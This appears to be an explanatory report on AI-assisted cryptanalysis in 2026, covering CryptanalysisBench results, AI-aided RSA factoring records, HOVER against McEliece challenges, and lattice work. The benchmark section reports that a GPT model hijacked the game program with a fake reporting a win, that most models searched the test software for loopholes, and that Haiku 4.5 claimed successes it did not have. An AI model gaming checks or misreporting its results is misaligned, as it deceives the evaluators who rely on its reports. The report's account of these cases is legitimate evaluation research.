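*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* argues from the LEA result that the danger lies in ciphers that have had less scrutiny than AES. The size of the improvement supports this. The data required for the 13-round attack on LEA fell from 2^98 plaintext pairs to 2^30 plaintexts in one step, which is hard to imagine for a cipher studied as closely as AES. But Anthropic chose which results to announce, and it also reported gains of less than tenfold against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. Large jumps may therefore be uncommon even among less-studied ciphers.

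Anthropic said in July that it planned to publish the LEA attack in full after more investigation. No full paper appears to have followed by early December, so other cryptanalysts can't yet tell which idea produced the improvement or whether it would work against similar ciphers.

Other companies have started similar projects. In December, EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reported that Meta had used AI models to extend a distinguisher on a weakened version of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds, from two rounds to four. The new distinguisher took 65,536 encryptions, whereas the earlier one had needed every permitted input. Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

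## CryptanalysisBench: language models tested on 191 schemes

CryptanalysisBench measures how often language models succeed at cryptanalysis. Anthropic's HAWK and AES results can't show this, because Anthropic chose which attacks to announce in July 2026. Fluri and colleagues ran five models on the benchmark, which contains 191 published schemes, and counted failures as well as successes. According to The Hacker News, it came out on 20 July, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, including Nasr and Carlini, who wrote the AES paper. The others are at universities in Switzerland, Israel and Germany.

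### Real schemes instead of toy ciphers

Earlier tests mostly used ciphers that people had broken long ago. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered 98% of the texts in the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter three places in the alphabet, and 96% of those in Morse code. It recovered about 1% of the texts in the Vigenère cipher, where the shift varies from letter to letter, and none of those encrypted with AES or RSA. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues gave models 2,358 similar decryption problems.

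Undoing a familiar encoding is a different skill from finding a weakness in a design. Some of these scores were also bound to be zero, because the AES texts used random 128-bit keys and nobody knows how to decrypt such a text without the key.

CryptanalysisBench consists of 183 candidates from NIST's competitions and eight other schemes, in two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical breaks, including SIKE. Tier 2 has the other 142 schemes. The researchers found no practical attack on 138 of them, and the remaining four, including Rainbow, have known attacks that run too slowly for the benchmark.

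A model is unlikely to break most of Tier 2 at full strength, so the researchers also made three weaker versions of these schemes. They wanted the easy version to take 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, the medium one up to 2^60 and the hard one up to 2^80. For ciphers such as AES, they cut the number of rounds, as is usual. For most other schemes, they had Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and propose weaker parameters. The resulting versions only roughly match the intended difficulty.

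Besides the two tiers, the benchmark has a challenge set of seven well-known ciphers, including AES, ChaCha, Present and Speck. The researchers reduced each cipher to the largest number of rounds for which an attack is known, where that attack needs more than 2^60 operations. A model has to find an attack efficient enough to run. Mythos Preview's improvement to the attack on seven-round AES wouldn't count, because it still needs 2^105 plaintexts. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover one of the two main results Anthropic announced that month. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only efficient attacks, and suggest adding theoretical ones by stating the security games in a language that lets a computer check proofs.

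### Checking an attack on fresh secrets

For each task, the model gets the scheme's source code and one or more security games to choose from. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the requests the game allows. The model must write an attack program that works without further help.

The benchmark software then runs this program again with new secrets. A key, forgery or collision is easy to check. In games where the attacker picks one of two answers, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would do only about 0.1% of the time.

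In the main test a model had two hours to develop its attack, and the finished program had another two hours to run, on eight processor cores. Each model tried every task twice and needed to succeed only once. The models could use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme or attacks on it, and the researchers checked the logs for violations.

Keeping the secrets in a separate program did not prevent all cheating. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program running the game and replaced it with a fake that reported a win, and the checking software accepted the result. In the final tests, most models looked for loopholes in the test software when they couldn't break a full-strength scheme. Opus 4.8 usually tried a real attack on its own copy of the scheme and then reported that it had failed.

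### What the scores measure

| Schemes broken | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

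Every model tested broke most of the Tier 1 schemes. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, broke the fewest, at 32, and Mythos 5 broke the most, at 42. In Tier 2, each model broke only 6 to 12 schemes at full strength. The researchers couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the tasks.

These percentages count every successful attack, including those that exploit a mistake in the program the model was given. The researchers read the models' logs to sort the successful attacks by cause. In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's successful attacks exploited a flaw in the scheme's design. In Tier 2, the five models together broke 14 different schemes at full strength, but very few of those attacks exploited a design flaw.

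| What the attack exploited | Schemes |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the design | SpoC, KINDI |
| A gap in the specification | LIMA, DAGS |
| A bug in the designers' program | Blender, COMET, Ding, EMBLEM, HiMQ-3, LAKE, LOCKER, pqNTRUSign, Ramstake, Twister |

If a specification has a gap, a programmer could follow it exactly and still produce something insecure. LIMA's specification doesn't require the recipient to reject non-standard encodings of a number, so two different byte strings can represent the same ciphertext. DAGS uses one hash function for three purposes, but its specification doesn't define how to keep them separate.

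In each of the ten bugs, the code departs from a clear specification. For example, a faulty routine in EMBLEM fills part of the public key with zeros. Fluri and colleagues left the designers' submitted programs unchanged because correcting and rechecking so many would have been a huge task, and the corrected versions would have differed from the ones the public had reviewed.

Shrinking a scheme to make a weaker version can also break it in ways unrelated to its design. In one reduced version of the hash function Twister, the program never reads the last part of the message, so finding a collision is trivial. Each model had eight or nine wins of this kind.

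The models' results differ much more when wins from bugs and artefacts are excluded. At the easy setting, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by real cryptanalysis, and the other four models broke between 13 and 21 each. At the hard setting, Mythos 5 broke about eight this way, and the others broke roughly one each. Those four score 7% to 8.5% in the table at this setting, which is 10 to 12 wins, so nearly all of their wins come from faulty programs and faulty reductions.

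In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) called the results early but worth watching. His post also links the benchmark to the HAWK and AES attacks, but those attacks came from separate projects, and HAWK isn't one of the 191 schemes.

### Two new design flaws

SpoC, a 2019 entry in NIST's lightweight cryptography competition, encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Its main component is a permutation, a fixed and reversible way of scrambling the scheme's internal state. A set of rules called the mode determines when to apply the permutation.

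The flaw is in the mode. When the input is empty, the SpoC-128 variant skips a scrambling step that normally protects the key, so an attacker who can request two suitable encryptions can recover the whole key. Earlier published attacks either only distinguished weakened versions of the permutation from random or needed a great deal of data against a smaller variant. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found the key-recovery attack independently, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it.

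KINDI, a post-quantum scheme from 2017, lets someone send a fresh secret key to the owner of a public key. An attacker can send altered ciphertexts to the owner of such a key and watch how the owner responds, as Galbraith and others did in 2016 with the method behind SIKE. The standard defence, which takes extra time, is for the recipient to re-encrypt the decrypted result and reject the ciphertext if the two ciphertexts don't match.

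KINDI's designers deliberately left out the check. Their submission includes an incorrect proof that only one ciphertext can decrypt to a given key, which would make the check unnecessary if it were true. Slightly altered ciphertexts can in fact give the same key, and Mythos 5 used this to recover the owner's secret key. The researchers believe nobody had reported the mistake in the proof before.

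Both flaws are simple to explain, and finding them required no new mathematics, only noticing a neglected special case in SpoC and a false statement in KINDI's proof. A careful reader of either submission might have found the flaw, but few people had much reason to look after NIST dropped the schemes. By that standard, these are smaller achievements than the HAWK attack, which improved on the work of specialists studying the same problem.

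They are also the benchmark's best evidence that models can discover flaws, since there was no known attack to recall. Fluri and colleagues say they can't rule out that related papers in the training data helped, though.

### Remembering or rediscovering

Tier 1 wins are harder to interpret because attacks on nearly all of these schemes have been public for years, so a model may have read them in training. The models had instructions to work from first principles and not to try to recall a solution, but these may have changed what the models wrote more than what they did. On one cipher, Mythos 5 wrote that it knew attacks existed but "must work from first principles."

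The logs contain some clear cases of recall. Claude models identified FEAL-4, a cipher from 1987, and named the standard attack on it, and Mythos 5 gave the exact difference to use from memory before writing any code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 used a general-purpose solver to find the key and didn't mention the attack. Sonnet 5 recalled the attack but also used a solver, so a model that names an attack may have broken the scheme in another way.

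The researchers reran Tier 1 with a description of the published attack among the files to see how much knowing the attack helps. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. In nearly half of the successful runs, the model never opened the description. Sonnet 5 once treated the description as a leaked solution and avoided it.

When the description did help, it usually identified which target to attack. Opus 4.8 had failed several tasks because it tried to recover a key when a forgery would have been enough. But the description could also mislead a model. Sonnet 5 had originally forged a signature in the scheme pqsigRM within seconds, but with the published paper available, it tried the paper's key recovery, which needs much more computation, and ran out of time.

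An attack published after the models were trained is a better test of discovery. For this test, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a signature scheme that won a place in South Korea's post-quantum competition. Biryukov and two colleagues published an efficient attack on its main component in May 2026, and the models all have reported training cutoffs of January 2026 or earlier.

An AIMer public key includes an initialisation vector (IV), a value that varies the computation. The attack applies if someone misuses the scheme by using one secret with many different IVs. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the attack is harder with fewer IVs. The 2026 paper contains a simple attack that needs about 109 IVs. Its main contribution is a more sophisticated attack that works with as few as 11.

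| IVs allowed | Models that succeeded | Running time of the paper's main attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (about 256) | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | Under a minute |
| 150 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Under a minute |
| 25 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Not given |
| 15 | None | About an hour |
| 11 | None | About 33 hours |

No model reproduced the paper's main attack at any level. The successful models all turned the problem into a large set of simple equations, as the paper's simple attack does. At 150 and 25 IVs, the two successful models combined pairs of equations to cancel some of the unknown terms. This trick, which the paper doesn't use, reduced the number of IVs needed to about 24, less than a quarter of what the paper's simple attack needs.

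The models therefore found an improvement they can't have copied from the paper, but they didn't find the paper's most important idea. Fluri and colleagues also take the omission as evidence that the models hadn't seen the paper, because a model that had would probably have tried that idea.

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25 IVs but failed with an unlimited number. An attacker can always ignore the extra IVs, so chance clearly affects single runs. The failures at 11 IVs show little if the models had the benchmark's usual two hours of running time, since the published attack takes 33 hours. The failures at 15 are more informative, because the published attack would have finished in time. All these results come from one scheme, and Fluri and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than decisive. They want to keep adding attacks newer than the models' training data.

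### Sixteen hours instead of two

The researchers also gave Mythos 5 eight times as long on the whole benchmark. Its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47 of 49 schemes, and the number of Tier 2 schemes it broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75.

Mythos 5 broke SIKE after 8.9 hours by programming the published attack by Castryck and Decru rather than discovering a new one. No model had broken SIKE in two hours, and Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 had failed even with that attack among their files. The signature scheme WalnutDSA took 3.5 hours to break, and RLCE-KEM, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, took 3.2.

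If each version of a Tier 2 scheme is counted separately, the longer run succeeded on 57 tasks that the shorter runs had failed. In about 49 of these, the model had found the weakness within two hours, and it had often worked out the whole attack. It needed the extra time to write and correct the program, find a faster method or let a search finish. For DME, a post-quantum scheme, the short run produced the necessary formula but no program, although the finished attack takes only seconds to run.

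Another 12 tasks went from a win to a loss, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to chance. Some of the 57 gains are probably due to chance too, so the net gain of 45 is a fairer measure of the longer run's effect.

Extra time helped little against the strongest targets. Mythos 5 broke nine more Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but mostly by exploiting bugs in the designers' programs.

### Is programming the main obstacle?

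Fluri and colleagues conclude that, in Tier 1, the models are limited by their ability to carry out an attack rather than to identify it. The time experiment and the failed runs both support this. In the failed runs, a model often identified the right weakness but then gave the problem to a general-purpose solver, which never returned an answer. On a reduced version of the cipher Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that it needed a differential or meet-in-the-middle attack, but went back to the solver each time. Sonnet 5 often had a correct analysis but didn't finish the files it had to submit.

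Older models had more of the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine Tier 1 schemes. On others it identified the exact weakness but then submitted a placeholder or a search that could never finish. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, broke none and often claimed success without having an attack. Sonnet 4.5's successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34, so this limit may not last long.

The conclusion is weaker outside Tier 1. A model can identify the weakness in an old, broken scheme partly because it has read about that weakness, which it can't have done for a new scheme. In the AIMer test, models stopped where they needed a new method. They usually concluded that full-strength Tier 2 schemes were secure, and 14 more hours rarely changed that. They may have been right, since many of these schemes may have no practical attack. For the same reason, Fluri and colleagues say they can never be sure how much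 of Tier 2 remains to be broken.

Programming and ideas aren't fully separate either. For MQDSS, a signature scheme, the short run produced an attack on a reduced version that needed 45 hours of processor time. The long run produced an almost instant one, which required a better idea as well as more time. The HAWK and AES projects also ran for days and produced new ideas, though with more computing and some human direction. Sixteen hours with standard software is a modest effort by comparison, so the benchmark probably underestimates what a well-funded attacker could do.

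In some of the tasks that Mythos 5 failed under both time limits, it had found a real collision or recovered a key but hadn't turned this into a program that met the benchmark's rules. Fluri and colleagues think a little human help at that stage could raise the scores considerably. An attacker who wants one particular key wouldn't need to meet the benchmark's rules.

### Schemes that few people have examined

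The attacks on SpoC and KINDI fit the idea that models will find most of their new attacks on schemes with little earlier scrutiny. NIST had dropped both schemes, and the models found nothing comparable in the full versions of better-known ciphers. Anthropic expects the same of schemes outside competitions and writes that many ciphers in use "have received less scrutiny than they deserve." Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but newer results also fit the idea.

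In November 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported running an unreleased model on Tier 2 with the original setup. The model found flaws in the designs of several more schemes at full strength:

- For Waterfall-256, a hash function from the SHA-3 competition, it found collisions in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. Earlier attacks had been purely theoretical.
- For Blender-256, from the same competition, it found collisions in at most 2.3 seconds.
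- For LOCKER, a post-quantum scheme, it recovered the shared secret in two seconds, after reducing a table that the attack needs from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes.
- For ROLLO-I, a related scheme that reached NIST's second round, it recovered an equivalent of the secret key in about six seconds.

Blender and LOCKER were both on the July list of schemes broken only through bugs in their programs. For LOCKER, MiniMax fixed bugs in the program before attacking the scheme itself. A bug can therefore hide a design flaw in a test like this one, because a model that breaks the scheme through the bug can stop there. The benchmark's count of two design flaws was already out of date four months after its release.

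MiniMax's model also found more than a dozen unreported bugs. One was a missing character in the program that checks signatures for the DRS scheme, which let anyone forge them. According to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), MiniMax released papers and code, so other people should be able to check the results. The company also reports forgeries and key recoveries against several recent peer-reviewed designs, not only schemes that NIST rejected long ago.

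*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports a similar pattern in published research. AI agents propose many possible attacks, nearly all wrong, and discard any that fail exact tests. A researcher reviews the rest. This process found eight published constructions that fail at the parameters their designers stated or don't meet their designers' claims. In one, an electronic voting protocol, a voter under pressure cannot hide how they voted.

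Olejnik and Naskrecki's targets weren't a random sample, so the eight failures don't show how often published schemes fail. They note that every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on." The hard mathematical problem was left unbroken, and the mistake was in how the designers had built on it. The same is true of SpoC, whose permutation is unbroken, and of KINDI, whose designers trusted a false proof. Cryptanalysts tend to focus on the underlying problems, which many schemes share, while the details of a single scheme may get only a few careful readers.

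SpoC had been public for seven years when it was broken, KINDI for nine, and Waterfall and Blender for about 18. Mythos 5 broke SpoC and KINDI within the two-hour limit using methods that cryptographers already knew, so most of the delay before those two breaks probably came from a lack of attention. A model can now examine every new proposal on the day it appears.

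## Public challenges: RSA numbers and McEliece keys

RSA and McEliece have had far more scrutiny than SpoC or KINDI. Both are public-key encryption schemes from the 1970s, and organisations have published challenge keys of different sizes for anyone to break. In 2026, AI helped break several of these keys. For RSA, coding agents made a well-known attack more efficient. For McEliece, a language model helped extend an attack from the same year.

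### How to factor an RSA number

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key, so RSA is secure only if factoring N is hard. A computer can multiply two 130-digit primes almost instantly, but it would never finish trying every possible prime to factor N, because about 3×10^127 primes have that length.

Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* traces the challenge numbers to a list that the company RSA Security published in 1991, with cash prizes. The contest ended long ago, but people still use the remaining numbers to measure progress. *New RSA number factored* points out that the names are confusing, because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others give it in bits. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits.

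The best known method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. A simpler relative of the method can factor 1,649 by hand:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32, and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
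- The difference 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

The full method starts by choosing polynomials that make useful remainders more common. It then collects billions of relations like the first two in the example, a stage called sieving. Finally, it solves an enormous system of equations to find which relations multiply together to give squares.

### Two records in sixteen days

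The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020, when a team factored RSA-250. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Schneier's blog, the computation took about 2,700 years of processor-core time, using tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Sieving accounted for 2,450 of those years. The team used CADO-NFS, an open-source implementation of the number field sieve.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260. He joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American at first reported that he seemed not to have used AI. Lu published his technical account six days later. kjfriedo summarises it in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

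Lu used the number field sieve with a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, and moved the computationally intensive stages to graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving, 643 for choosing polynomials and 467 for the final equations. The main computation took about two weeks. It collected 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the final system had about 656 million rows. Lu estimated the equivalent cost at $414,000.

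Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, a co-author of the HAWK paper, factored RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

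Neither record involved a new factoring algorithm. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped Lu write and optimise the GPU code, tune its parameters and organise the computation. Lu attributed the result to better engineering of a known algorithm and estimated that sieving was about ten times cheaper than in the previous public state of the art. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise describes Weis's work as coordinating computing capacity.

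The agents' contribution is hard to separate from that of the hardware. Both men worked at AI companies, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they ran the software on idle machines. Few academic teams have hundreds of spare GPUs. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit." The agents supplied some of the programming time, and specialists could probably have factored RSA-260 earlier if they had had the machines and enough time to program.

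### What the records mean for larger keys

The standard estimate of the number field sieve's work, without its lower-order terms, is

exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e^x. The length of the key enters mainly through a cube root, so doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises the exponent by only about a third. This is why RSA keys have to be so much longer than AES keys. The formula is too rough to give the actual number of operations, but it is useful for comparing sizes.

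| Key size | Work compared with 829 bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | RSA-250, factored in 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | RSA-260, factored on 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 7 | RSA-896, factored on 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | Old keys, now deprecated |
| 2,048 bits | 2.3×10^11 | Keys in common use |

The estimates agree fairly well with experience. Thomé expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. Weis used about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, while the formula predicts 2.6. The type of GPU could easily explain the difference, so there is little evidence that Weis's software was much more efficient than Lu's.

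At these sizes, a tenfold reduction in computation makes it possible to break keys about 80 bits longer. The record rose by 67 bits in September, so more efficient sieving could account for the whole rise.

A 2,048-bit key is still about 3.5×10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same figure and lists RSA-2048 as unbroken. If computing time grew by that factor from Weis's computation, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. Another tenfold saving would still leave about 100 billion.

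Ivezic reports Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. The formula supports this view. By its estimate, factoring such a key is about 30 times harder than factoring RSA-896 and would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. At the price Lu assumed, that would cost around $28 million. The real cost could be higher, because the final system of equations is difficult to split between machines, but a large company or a government could afford it.

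In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind further reduced the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a more efficient way to forge signatures and another to factor keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5. Even if that entire reduction applied to factoring, it would be equivalent to shortening the key by fewer than 50 bits.

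Forging an RSA signature doesn't require factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. The factoring formula therefore gives an upper limit on the work needed to attack RSA, and some uses may take less work to break.

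AI has also contributed to the theory of factoring. The number field sieve's estimated speed had depended on unproven assumptions about how often useful relations turn up. On 25 November 2026 Cogentic, a system of AI agents built by Google, proved without such assumptions that an algorithm can factor any whole number with a running time that grows at the same kind of rate. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, dates the previous best proven result to 1992. That result had a square root in the exponent, where the new one has a cube root. But Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the security company Ledger, points out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the proof doesn't provide a faster way to factor, so recommended key lengths stay the same.

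### McEliece: hiding a message behind errors

McEliece encryption uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In the simplest such code, the sender repeats every bit three times. If 111 arrives as 101, the receiver takes a majority vote and recovers the original bit, 1.

In McEliece, the sender encodes the message with the recipient's public key and then flips a fixed number of bits. The recipient can correct these errors because they know the code's hidden structure. The code should look random to anyone else, and correcting errors in a random code is very hard.

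The hidden structure is a binary Goppa code. The key's owner chooses a secret polynomial of degree t and a secret list of n numbers from a number system with 2^m elements. These determine a table of bits, which the owner scrambles and publishes. The code can correct t errors in a block of n bits.

An attacker can try to correct the errors without knowing the structure, which reveals one message, or try to recover the structure from the public table, which reveals the key. Attacks on the structure made unusual progress in 2026. Saarinen lists five, with very rough descriptions of how their work grows:

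| Attack | Result | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pfaffian modelling | Key recovery | Polynomial, for codes with very little redundancy |
| Higher-order vanishing | Distinguisher | Not given |
| Higher-order vanishing, extended | Key recovery | Not given |
| Rank-2 | Key recovery | Slower than exponential |
| Holdout | Distinguisher | Slightly faster than polynomial |

Each attack works only for some choices of n, m and t, and sometimes only for some keys. McEliece has no single measure of size comparable to the bit length in RSA, so a growth rate for one family of parameters may not help predict the rate for another.

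Higher-order vanishing relies on a pattern in the columns of a Goppa code's table. Before scrambling, each column consists of the powers of one secret number a, all multiplied by another number c, so it begins c, ca, ca². If x, y and z are these three entries, then y² − xz is zero for every column. Scrambling changes the form of this polynomial but doesn't eliminate it. The attack searches for polynomials that are zero at every column and whose derivatives are also zero there, just as x² and its derivative are both zero at x = 0. A random code of suitable size should have no such polynomials.

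This gives a distinguisher. *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert, 2026) used the structure of the polynomials to recover keys as well. Hemmert, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, broke several previously unbroken public challenges.

### HOVER

*HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) made Hemmert's attack much faster for some parameters. Hemmert's method produces a small set of relations, which are mixtures of m special ones. Each special relation points in a secret direction, and finding these directions took a computationally intensive search.

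HOVER replaces the search with linear algebra. It solves linear equations to find all the transformations that turn every relation into another valid relation. In the favourable case, these transformations behave exactly like the number system the owner used to build the code, and the secret directions are the ones they stretch without turning. In other cases, HOVER may report failure.

Saarinen says he found the main shortcut with a large language model, though he had plenty of influence over the result himself. In his talk on the year's cryptanalysis, he says models can't reliably solve anything very advanced from a single prompt, so a person has to direct the work and keep asking for code and tests. He also has models from different companies check each other, because they have different training.

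He tested HOVER on challenges from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in the United Arab Emirates. TII had run a year-long competition from May 2023 and awarded $22,000 in prizes. The number in each challenge's name is supposed to indicate the work needed to find the key, as a power of two. The highest-numbered challenge anyone had solved by the May 2024 deadline was TII-83.

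| Challenge | n | t | Time | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII-252 | 1,008 | 11 | 6 min 15 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 1,009 | 11 | 3 min 11 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-240 | 1,010 | 11 | 3 min 6 s | 2.7 GiB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-213 | 496 | 10 | 6 h 45 min | 144 GiB | 28-core server |
| TII-129 | 509 | 9 | 4 h 30 min | 80 GiB | 28-core server |

Saarinen published the keys and checked them with TII's own scripts. He notes that the five keys would have earned $50,000 if submitted before the deadline. The jump from TII-83 to TII-252 is not all due to the language model, since Hemmert had already broken further challenges without HOVER.

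### What "252" measures

A laptop could never do 2^252 operations, let alone in six minutes. The TII-252 label refers to the number of operations the crudest possible attack needs to try every secret polynomial with every possible set of n numbers, spending about n³ steps checking each combination, so it isn't a security level in the usual sense.

The labels don't rank the challenges by difficulty. TII-129 has by far the lowest number in the table, yet it took about 40 times as long as TII-252 and needed a server with 30 times the memory.

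By the same formula, the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the standardised form of the scheme, would have a label of about 3,270. Its designers intend it to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. It uses n = 3,488 and t = 64, so its secret polynomial has nearly six times the degree of TII-252's. HOVER works on codes of low degree, and Saarinen's analysis doesn't indicate that HOVER in its present form threatens Classic McEliece.

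Bernstein, who is on the Classic McEliece team, predicted this confusion. According to a history of the dispute on his site cr.yp.to (2026), he complained the day after TII announced the challenges that TII was leaving out one of the scheme's central defences, and said that algebraic attacks on the challenges would be "unsurprising." A few days later he warned that people would wrongly take such a break as a problem for McEliece itself. He had an interest in defending the scheme, but he made the prediction three years before the attacks. Saarinen is more favourable to the challenges and credits their variety with encouraging research into different parameters.

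The Classic McEliece Team has been just as sceptical of attacks on the standard sizes. Its *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (June 2026) responded to a suggestion that someone could recover a key for the smallest version in 2^610 operations. Even if that were correct, the attack would take far more work than trying every 256-bit AES key. The team also pointed to a 2002 paper that presented algebraic attacks as an important threat to AES, which is still unbroken.

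The Holdout attack is harder to dismiss. Published estimates suggest it would take about 2^114 operations against the smallest standard size, compared with 2^151 for the best attack that corrects the errors directly. But Holdout is a distinguisher, which tells public keys apart from random data, and Classic McEliece's security proofs don't rely on its public keys looking random. The paper also sketches a way to decrypt messages, but doesn't include a complete test of it, even on a toy version. Saarinen has found neither convincing evidence that the decryption would work against Classic McEliece nor clear evidence that it wouldn't.

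### Cheaper attacks and wider ones

The GPU version of the number field sieve gives roughly the same proportional saving on every key near the current record size. People can use the growth formula to work out which keys are now at risk, and they can fix the problem by moving to longer keys. The sieve is decades old, so the agents shortened the time between knowing how to attack a key of this size and doing it. This mainly affects 1,024-bit keys, which users should already have replaced.

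HOVER's effect varies much more across parameters. It can recover a TII-252 key in minutes, but that time can't be extrapolated to Classic McEliece, because the relations it needs may not exist or may not separate cleanly at higher degrees. Longer keys are also a less certain defence, since the next idea might work on a different range of parameters. Someone choosing McEliece parameters has to judge, without a formula, which parameters this family of attacks could reach.

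For new schemes, faster progress of the second kind probably matters more. Some attacks need a long series of ideas, and HOVER added one to such a series within months of Hemmert's paper, with a language model supplying the main step. Human teams were also moving quickly on McEliece that year, so the time saved may have been small. A model that could do this regularly would shorten the time between one idea and the next, including for schemes that nobody has yet weakened.

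## A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It produced the results with unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that protects both standards. For large enough problems the algorithm is much faster than any earlier method, but at the sizes people use it takes vastly more work than previously known attacks.

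### Why the standards use structured lattices

ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber, lets two people agree on a secret key. ML-DSA is a signature scheme. NIST standardised both in August 2024, according to Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026). In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan points out that most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it too. ML-DSA is spreading more slowly.

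Both schemes rely on a variant of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving equations that contain small unknown errors. In plain LWE, every coefficient is an independent random number, so the lattice an attacker has to search is unstructured, meaning it has no special pattern.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use Module-LWE, which groups the numbers into polynomials of the same kind as HAWK's, in a symbol ζ with ζ^n = −1. Take n = 2. If the public polynomial is 3 + 2ζ and the secret is s + tζ, their product is

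(3s − 2t) + (2s + 3t)ζ.

This gives two equations about the secret from only two random numbers, 3 and 2. The second equation reuses the coefficients of the first, swapped and with one sign changed. Plain LWE would need four random numbers for two equations.

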